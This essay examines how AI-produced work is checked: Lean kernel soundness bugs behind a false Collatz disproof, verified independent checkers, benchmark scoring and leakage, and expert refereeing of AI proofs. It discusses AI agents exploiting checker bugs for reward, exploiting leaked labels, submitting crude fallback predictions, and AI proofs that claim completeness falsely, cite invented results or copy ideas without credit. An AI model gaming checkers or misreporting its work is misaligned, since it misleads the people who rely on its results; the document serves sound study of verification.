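A clean build of the proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine quickly ran out of memory when he tried it, and that he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a bigger machine.

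The result is correct but not pleasant to use. In Claude's own assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file, and about a fifth of the lines are verbatim copies. Moving to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the proof files. Famous theorems appear only in the special cases that the argument needs. Buzzard nevertheless concluded that AI formalizations are now robust enough to build on. That is clearly true for the agents, whose later proofs depend on thousands of earlier ones, but mathematicians who want to cite a general theorem will mostly have to look elsewhere.

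### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Nobody can read 13 million lines, so everything depends on the checker. In July 2026 the checker failed in public.

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI help, that contained no `sorry`. The official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted it.

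De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel dropped some parts of a certain kind of definition without checking them. Someone could hide nonsense in those parts and use it to derive a contradiction, which implies every statement, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. nanoda did check those parts, but because of an unrelated bug it failed to check a name in a different kind of expression. Kumar's file contained exactly the kind of nonsense that the old version of nanoda accepted.

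On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan cut the file down to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. The bug in nanoda had been fixed the week before, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The bug wasn't a complete surprise. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that Lean 3 never had a reported soundness bug, meaning a bug that lets the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean 4 added features to the kernel, largely for speed, and these introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro concludes that trying harder isn't enough, and that a proof assistant needs testing, independent checkers and a formal proof that the checker itself is correct.

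### How much belongs in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, thinks Lean's soundness bugs come from its design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and makes two complaints about Lean.

Paulson objects that Lean's kernel contains too much. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested inductive types, whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type. An example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel has rules for these types built in, while Isabelle derives the types from a few basic principles, which takes a lot of tedious work. Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison of theft and honest toil, and likens Lean's approach to theft. Because Isabelle's derivation happens outside the kernel, a mistake in it can't produce a false theorem.

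Paulson also objects to storing proofs. Lean keeps each proof as a term so that other programs can recheck it. In the older design that Isabelle follows, the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof. Paulson compares Lean's stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere but won't start when you need it. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

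That last point was out of date within days. After the Collatz affair, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. They found more, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught them all. De Moura also points out that the false disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and worked only against an old version of one of them.

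The Collatz file got its bad definition to the kernel by skipping Lean's normal input checks. De Moura disagrees with suggestions to remove the features that made this possible, because an attacker could also tamper with the compiled files or the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. The best argument for stored proofs is that if you don't trust whoever wrote the code, you can export the proof as plain data and check it on another machine without running any of their code.

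Paulson has the better case on the size of the kernel, and some of the later work on Lean has moved in his direction. In August the Lean developer Joachim Breitner released a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold. Paulson was asking for this kind of construction, though it was done outside the official kernel.

### Would an AI cheat unasked?

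A model that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof can also earn the reward by exploiting a bug in Lean. De Moura warns in his slides that AI agents trained this way will exploit every shortcut. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attacks and recommends checking them with comparator.

So far the danger seems theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He considered the apparent exceptions publicity stunts. This is one person's experience, but he works on Lean's checkers and would probably have heard of a real case. But the summer's bug hunt shows that models can find such bugs when people ask them to, which is reason enough to fix the checkers first.

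### Checkers that come with a proof

Lean's developers responded in October with a new command, `lake check`. The command exports a finished project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels that now come with Lean: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron.

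Four extra kernels do not provide four fully independent checks. In July, Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because that part of the design was copied from there.

con-leche is different because it has a proof of its own. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, a model turns each type into a set and each term into a member of that set. A contradiction would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche can never accept one. This rules out every programming mistake of the Collatz kind, including ones that nobody has thought of. The extra safety doesn't slow it down either. con-leche needs fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

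The guarantee still depends on a few things:

- **The set theory has to be consistent.** Carneiro's earlier work, which con-leche follows, used the standard axioms plus "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, since by a theorem of Kurt Gödel no consistent system this powerful can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians would accept it.
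- **The official kernel has to be right about this one proof.** It is the program that checked con-leche's consistency proof, so there is some circularity. Rechecking that proof with nanoda would reduce the risk.
- **The compiler and the runtime have to work.** They turn con-leche's code into a running program, and the consistency proof doesn't cover them.

The last of these is a practical worry. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which includes a screenshot of Lean marking an absurdly short proof as checked. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel's logic, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

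con-ron is meant to protect against faults like that. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past two different compilers and runtimes, and it is very unlikely that both have the same bug.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which gave the new checkers a much bigger job. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2.

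The mathematician Andrew Sutherland recorded the first day of checking in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof took up 62 gigabytes. Two proof checkers accepted it, nanoda after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche after a little over three minutes on 64.

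lean4lean hit its step limit on five files and passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest version of Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche did support it. These were limits of the software, not errors in the proof, and a checker should give no verdict when it can't check a proof.

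Alpöge used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the string bug. That matters little, because nanoda and con-leche both worked from the exported data. Nanoda is written in Rust, and Sutherland's instructions are to build con-leche with a later version of Lean.

On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. The official kernel, con-ron and several third-party checkers had also checked the exported proof. The communities describe the guarantee behind con-leche and con-ron as a proof "relative to set theory", the first of the assumptions listed above.

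So checking a proof of a famous open problem took about a day. Reviewers spent two months intensively checking Wiles's first proof before anyone found the gap. But the reviewers who found it understood the argument, whereas a kernel's result doesn't explain the proof. The communities end their statement by looking forward to the work of explaining the new ideas in Alpöge's proof.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a related objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't studied the arguments himself. That is true for most people, but the verification is at least easy to check, because anyone whose computer has about 50 GB of memory can download Sutherland's files and run con-leche on them.

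Running external kernels may become harder as Lean projects grow. De Moura mentions one project of over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says the current way of running these kernels won't scale to that size. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on checkers that can process a library in stages instead of starting again each time.

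## The case for scoring models on unseen data

A proof assistant cannot check a model of house prices, because there is no theorem to prove. But a program can score the model by comparing its predictions with the recorded prices of held-out sales. Nobody has to decide which model is correct.

### How held-out scoring works

A model builder usually splits the data into three sets. The builder fits the model on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between versions of it (for example, with and without a squared term for age), and scores the finished model on the test set, which is kept unseen until then. Without the split, the best-scoring "model" of the Ames sales would be a list of every house and its price, which would make no errors on those houses but would be useless for any other. Overfitting is the common form of this problem, in which a model learns accidents of its training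 data that don't recur elsewhere.

A loss function converts errors into a score. For prices, the usual choice is mean squared error, the average of (actual price − predicted price)². Suppose three test houses sold for $120,000, $150,000 and $200,000, and the model predicted $130,000, $145,000 and $180,000. The errors are $10,000, $5,000 and $20,000, so the square root of the mean squared error is about $13,200. If the outcome is a category, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right.

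The online platform Kaggle has run competitions on this plan since 2010. Entrants receive the training data and a set of test cases without the outcomes, then submit their predictions. As Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder*, Kaggle uses part of the test set for a public leaderboard that entrants can see during the competition. It uses the rest for a private leaderboard, which decides the final ranking.

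### Any method may compete

Leo Breiman made the classic argument for scoring models on unseen data in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). One culture assumes that the data came from a particular kind of equation plus noise, fits that equation and draws conclusions from its coefficients. The other treats the mechanism as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and thought it had led them to questionable conclusions. Several quite different equations will often pass the usual tests of fit on the same data, so passing those tests proves little, whereas a model is less likely to predict new cases well by accident.

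In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), David Donoho describes the common task framework, which developed around this idea. It requires a public training set, competitors working on the same task, and a referee that automatically scores their entries on data they can't see. Donoho follows the linguist Mark Liberman in crediting the framework with much of the progress in fields such as machine translation, and calls it the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

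Scoring models on unseen data is attractive because nobody has to defend a method. Pardoe counted a half-bathroom as 0.1 of a bathroom, and a colleague might prefer 0.5. If the client only wants good predictions, they can try both. A straight line and a neural network with a billion parameters are scored the same way, and whoever scores them doesn't need to understand either. This suits AI agents particularly well, because they can produce more models than anyone has time to read. However, the score covers only the predictions, not any written report that accompanies them.

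### Agents on old Kaggle competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into a benchmark for AI agents. Kaggle often keeps its test outcomes secret even after a competition ends. In those cases the researchers made a new test set, usually from 10% of the public training data, and checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new versions. An agent gets the data and a time limit, and must train a model to produce the predictions rather than write in answers it remembers. It can check that its file has the right format but never sees its score.

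The benchmark then places the agent's score on the original private leaderboard and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |

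The main score on MLE-bench is the share of attempts that win any medal. In 2024 the best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 16.9%. In October 2026, *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 78.2%, apparently the highest result so far. In this system, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take turns working on shared files. Each runs at most five experiments per turn and starts every turn with an empty memory. The pair had six hours per competition on one graphics processor. The better of the two models working alone for the same time scored 72.4%. Li and colleagues used newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in a separate experiment on speeding up code, so higher MLE-bench scores will probably follow soon.

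A month later, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported a rate of 76.0% in *Pro² Agent*, with 48 hours per competition, and wrongly called it the highest on the full benchmark.

The 78% figure is not a head-to-head win over human experts. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can use techniques that didn't exist when many of the competitions ran. The humans and agents also often faced different test sets. Still, only nine people had won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions when the benchmark came out, so the agents' range is impressive.

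*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of rebuilt test sets by choosing competitions that still accept late entries, so Kaggle does the scoring. Its hard set has 54 competitions, the oldest from 2017. The tested models won medals in between 0% and 4.8% of them, and the best, GPT-5.1, beat the median human entry only 14.3% of the time. Most models produced a valid submission file in well over half of the competitions, but they tended to stop once they had one. When agents hit a technical obstacle, they often abandoned a proper model and submitted a crude prediction, such as the median outcome for every case.

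These results are already dated. On the 22 easiest competitions in MLE-bench, GPT-5.1 won medals 22.7% of the time in Nie and colleagues' simple set-up, while Li and colleagues' pair of agents reached 84.8%. A current system would very likely do much better on the hard set too.

### How much of a score is luck?

A test set is a sample, so a score on it has a margin of error. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

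√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For p = 0.85 and n = 10,000, the standard error is √(0.1275 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0036, or 0.36 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy will fall between 84.3% and 85.7%. With 100 test cases, the standard error would be 3.6 points.

The highest score among many models tends to overstate that model's accuracy, even if nobody cheats or looks at the test set beforehand. Suppose 200 models all have a true accuracy of exactly 85% and make their errors independently, and each score has a standard error of 0.36 points. On average, the highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.75 standard errors above the mean, which here is almost exactly one point. The winner will therefore score about 86% on the test set but about 85% on fresh data.

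Real models tend to fail on the same hard cases, which reduces the winner's bonus and makes it easier to compare two models directly. If two models are each about 85% accurate on 10,000 cases, and exactly one of them is right on just 4% of those cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.04 ÷ 10,000), or 0.2 percentage points. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.5 points. Blum and Hardt ran paired tests on the ten leading entries in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

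MLE-bench has a similar problem because it has only 75 competitions. The best published system before the autumn, *ScienceFlow* (2026) from Huawei, averaged 70.2% over three runs with a standard error of 1.2 points, so a single run typically varies by about 2 points. Chen and colleagues' 24-hour result, 70.7% from one run, is therefore no evidence of a better system, but the 8-point gap to Li and colleagues' result is too large to be noise from rerunning. It is less certain that the same gap would appear on 75 other competitions, because if the 75 were a random sample, a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 5 points.

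The score also depends on the number of attempts. When Chan and colleagues counted a competition as won if any of eight attempts earned a medal, o1-preview's success rate doubled from 16.9% to 34.1%.

### Using the test set again

The 200-model calculation assumes that someone fixed all 200 models before seeing any scores. In practice, people look at a score, change the model and try again, and each score gives away a little about the hidden outcomes. Blum and Hardt show how far an attacker could take this on a yes/no problem without building a model at all:

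1. Submit many files of random guesses.
2. Keep the ones that happen to score better than 50%.
3. For each test case, submit the majority answer among the files that remain.

Each of those files agrees with the hidden outcomes slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these advantages. With 4,000 public test cases and 400 random files, the final submission should score about 57% on the public leaderboard but 50% on the private one, because it contains no information about the private test cases.

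Blum and Hardt's remedy is the Ladder, a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. This hides small lucky gains, so an attacker can't build on them. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that k submissions can create grows in proportion to √(k ÷ n). The Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly with the cube root of (log(k) ÷ n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first by 10 and the second by about 1.26.

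The Ladder requires identifying each entrant, because an entrant with many accounts gets many separate sets of scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a more general tool, Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and Thresholdout checks whether the gap between the model's training and held-out scores exceeds a threshold that includes random noise. If it doesn't, Thresholdout returns the training score, which the analyst already knew. If it does, Thresholdout returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

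If the threshold is 2 points, an analyst whose model scores 90% on the training data and 89.5% on the held-out data gets back 90%, and learns only that the model isn't badly overfitting. If a second model scores 96% and 88%, the analyst gets back roughly 88%, and learns that the model overfits. The analyst therefore learns very little about the held-out data except when a model overfits. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of times overfitting is detected grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method, treats the limit on detections as a weakness.

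However, the guarantee requires a very large held-out set. Suppose an analyst wants to test 1,000 models, allow for ten caught mistakes, and have 95% confidence that every answer is within 5 points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues' theorem guarantees this with about 70 million held-out cases. If the analyst had fixed all 1,000 models in advance, about 2,100 would be enough. The theorem covers the worst case and its constants are loose, so a much smaller set would probably work in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

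Real competitions seem to suffer surprisingly little of this damage. In the photo-quality competition, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, and the leaders did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle competitions (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use the leaderboard only to see whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

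That is reassuring about human entrants, but an agent's developers may behave differently. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) describes a study on the 22 easy MLE-bench competitions in which grades were visible between rounds of development and influenced later engineering. The paper discloses this and warns that its medal count doesn't estimate how a finished agent would do in one attempt. The comparison table in Chen et al. leaves out submissions that used feedback from the test set, which seems the right policy.

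### Leaks

Leakage gives a model information during the test that it wouldn't have in real use. It has probably done more harm than overfitting to leaderboards. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting around 300 papers. They also reanalysed studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. The complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the leaks.

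MLE-bench has leaks too. In one of its competitions, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, but the data include a field naming the giver, which reveals the outcome. OpenAI's *mle bench* page lists three other competitions whose files reveal test answers. The four make up 5.3% of the benchmark, so an agent that found all the leaks could gain up to 5.3 points. In a fifth competition, on recognising spoken words, some of the same speakers appear in both the training and test data, so a model can do well partly by learning particular voices.

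A February 2026 entry called Disarray scored 77.8% on the official leaderboard, with a mark showing that its makers disclosed using leaked labels. The best entries without the mark scored 61.3%. OpenAI has put off repairing the files until a second version of the benchmark, because fixing them now would make old and new scores incomparable. That is defensible, but the mark depends on disclosure, and an agent could use a leaked field without its makers noticing.

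Nie and colleagues found a related fault in benchmarks that ask questions about a data file. When they withheld the files, models still answered many questions correctly, and average performance on the QRData benchmark dropped by only 40.5%. The models may have remembered the data or guessed from general knowledge. Nie and colleagues now give each question to five models without the file and discard the question if at least three answer correctly.

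### The wrong test or the wrong score

A clean test set can still be a poor guide to later performance. A random split of old house sales measures how well a model predicts other sales from the same years and market. If interest rates double, the model may fail badly, and the client could not have known this from its test score. Holding out the most recent sales instead of a random selection is a better test of future performance, though it can't measure the effect of a change that hasn't happened yet.

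Even small differences between test sets can affect scores. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test. Models that did better on the old test mostly did better on the new one too, so the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than overfitting.

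Someone also has to choose the loss function, and that choice can change which model scores best. Suppose two houses are worth $100,000 and $400,000. Model A overprices the first by $20,000 and gets the second exactly right, while Model B gets the first right and overprices the second by $40,000. Model A has the lower squared error in dollars, but Model B has the lower percentage error, since it is off by 10% on one house and A is off by 20%. A lender and a tax office might reasonably prefer different models.

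The same thing happens with medals. Chen and colleagues' agent won medals in 76.0% of competitions, against 62.7% for an earlier system, MARS+, but MARS+ won more golds, 33.8% against 25.3%. *MLE-World* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a competition to spot cactuses in aerial photographs, where 150 teams have a perfect score, so an entry that scores 0.99996 out of 1 wins no medal. In the paper's experiments, one search method earned twice as many golds as another, but the second produced valid files more often and had an average rank 10.4 percentile points higher. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on average rank, which is sensible for comparing agents because a medal threshold discards most of the information in a score.

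### Equally good predictions from different models

Even with better test sets and metrics, models that use different variables can score almost equally well. Breiman, who argued strongly for prediction, called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and Breiman observed that many of the resulting equations usually fit within 1% of the best one. Two analysts could therefore give a client conflicting explanations of what drives prices, with practically the same scores.

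Breiman thought that explanation was still possible and that a model which predicts more accurately gives more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. Predictive accuracy is a sound minimum standard, since there is little reason to believe an explanation that predicts badly. But it doesn't help to choose among explanations that predict equally well, and when they predict differently, it sometimes favors the wrong one.

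Galit Shmueli explains in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that a model that leaves out a real cause can predict better than the true model, because estimating a small effect from limited data adds noise. For example, if the prices in 100 house sales vary randomly by about $20,000 each, estimating the effect of one more variable, unrelated to the others, adds an error of about $20,000 ÷ √100 = $2,000 to a typical prediction. If a typical difference in that variable changes the price by only $1,000, the model predicts better without it. Someone who took the smaller model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the variable has no effect.

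It is also easy to mistake accurate prediction for evidence of causation. Property tax bills usually depend on assessed values, so a model that uses last year's bill could predict sale prices very well. But raising a house's tax bill would not make the house worth more. A high score on held-out sales can't reveal this, because nobody changed the tax bills in those sales to see what would happen to the price.

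## The case for expert review

When two models predict house prices equally well but explain them differently, somebody has to read the analysis. Most proofs need a human reader too, because mathematicians rarely write them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Expert review gives this job to people who work in the field, as academic journals do when they decide what to publish.

An expert can judge an answer without a reference answer, a formal statement or a test set. A good referee can accept a proof that nobody anticipated and can notice when a confidently worded paragraph leaves out the hardest step. Referees also know the literature, so they can tell whether an idea is new and, if it isn't, whose it was. The best evidence on how expert review works for AI answers comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished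 research.

### From a message board to a panel of referees

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten research questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, and they kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with an AI system. They wrote that for now only a human expert could assess the AI systems' answers, but they set no grading scheme and left the discussion to a public message board.

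The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proofs Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI* reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much a person had helped. According to Scientific American, several outside submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked.

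For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Before the test, each contributor supplied a problem, an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, and a statement of what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find. Another expert refereed each human proof. The contributors also tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes each, and the models solved none of the final ten in these trials. The organisers dropped two candidates because the literature made them easy. This filtering probably made the batch harder than a random sample of small research problems.

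Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was given a single prompt. The others were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and organises its work: ProofCouncil (from a team mostly at ETH Zurich), the UCLA Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus. Each system had one attempt of up to 24 hours, without human help. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers turned down offers to test the AI companies' most advanced internal models because they wanted to test only what the public could use. Server errors stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, which left 39 solutions.

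Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. They saw the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and two or three of them read each one. They could give four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any complaints are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that the author can readily correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but fixing the flaw would take significant work.
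- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the right background repairing the gap. The revision was minor if the referees were confident enough in the repair that they wouldn't need to see it. The editors then combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict for each solution.

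| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The top two grades counted as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus's result may be unfairly low, because its makers found signs that a technical fault had corrupted the run.

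### Accepting a route that nobody planned

Problem 3 is the best example of what referees can do that an answer key can't. It starts with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each weight has its own coin, which independently comes up heads with probability p. The weights whose coins come up heads are added up, and their total is p on average. The problem asks for which values of p the chance of the total being at least p is itself at least p, whatever the weights.

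Ruling out the larger values is easy. If p is between 1/2 and 1, take two weights of 1/2. The total reaches p only if both coins come up heads, which has probability p², and p² is less than p. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, take three weights of 1/3. The total now reaches p only with at least two heads, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

and this is also less than p in that range. At p = 0.4, for example, it is 0.352.

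Small values of p are much harder. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but think a proof might be as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. Their own proof covers only p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, so they did not have a complete answer to the problem they set.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both submitted proofs for the whole range up to 1/3. Each proof relied on two lemmas that don't seem to appear in the papers it cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas, pointed out that one of ChatGPT's would imply a form of another open conjecture, and rejected both proofs. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for p = 2/k appears to be new, and all three referees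 recommended minor revisions.

A program that checked each final answer against the answer the experts suspect is true would have accepted the two invalid proofs and rejected the valid one.

Problem 5 is to determine whether a heat equation with random noise and a singular force has at most one long-run equilibrium. The contributors had spent four or five weeks on their proof. ProofCouncil found a different proof, which established a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called it essentially flawless.

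The task in problem 9 was to find a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, that is, to describe a set of objects that they count. ProofCouncil, UCLA and ChatGPT each found a different interpretation, none of which matched the human one, and all three passed. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was the nicest of the AI-written answers, simpler than the human interpretation but a bit more contrived. A program could compare the numbers that each formula gives, but it would be hard to write one that recognises a natural interpretation.

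### Skipped steps and borrowed ideas

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees repeatedly complained that AI solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. On problem 8, ChatGPT dealt with easy material at length, then gave the crucial step one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

One of the less obvious gaps was in ChatGPT's proof for problem 5, which cited a result as if it held everywhere. The result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

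Other errors were obvious to a specialist. For problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper doesn't contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement that ChatGPT had to prove. For problem 10, Momus invented a definition and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the general concept.

Lean would have rejected all of these proofs, since its kernel doesn't accept an appeal to "standard arguments" as a proof step. But somebody would have had to formalize them first, and a failed formal proof wouldn't show how much of the original was worth keeping. The referees could estimate that, and one of them thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's proof for problem 10.

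Proof assistants also don't check who had an idea first. Problem 2 is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz answered in a 2025 paper. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places and reused its terms and labels without citing it. UCLA cited two earlier authors but not Schwartz. One referee, evidently Schwartz, found that shocking. The editors said a journal would have flagged this kind of borrowing as plagiarism if a human had submitted it.

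Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions, including at least 11 of the 17 that passed. Solutions with bad citations could pass because, under the rules, any correct and comprehensible proof received "minor revisions" or better. That rule is reasonable for testing whether AI can prove theorems, but it makes a grade of "minor revisions" hard to interpret. The same grade can go to a correct proof that uses someone else's ideas without credit and to an original proof with a small mistake.

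### The third batch

The third batch, in October 2026, fixed this problem by scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems: GPT-6 Astra on its own; a new version of ProofCouncil that mainly used GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic's Siege; the MerLean harness; and Humanize, which ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

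First Proof (2026) announced in *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark* that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Humanize solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors. Together, the systems solved all ten problems.

The solutions' writing was worse than their mathematics. Four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition.

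First Proof also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. To see how this works, suppose that a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong proof loses 1 and no answer scores 0. A system that has probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

points if it answers, so it should answer only when q is above 1/2. If wrong proofs scored 0, it would never lose anything by submitting one, although two or three experts would still have to read it. In June, ChatGPT's flawed answer to problem 5 claimed to be a complete and unconditional proof. In October, Siege left some problems unanswered.

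By First Proof's count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, that count seems to include credit for problem 6, since the published June verdicts give it six passes, not seven. The problems were new, the human proofs could run to 12 pages instead of eight, and the scoring had changed, so the two batches shouldn't be added together and the whole gain can't be attributed to progress in AI.

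### How far can you trust the referees?

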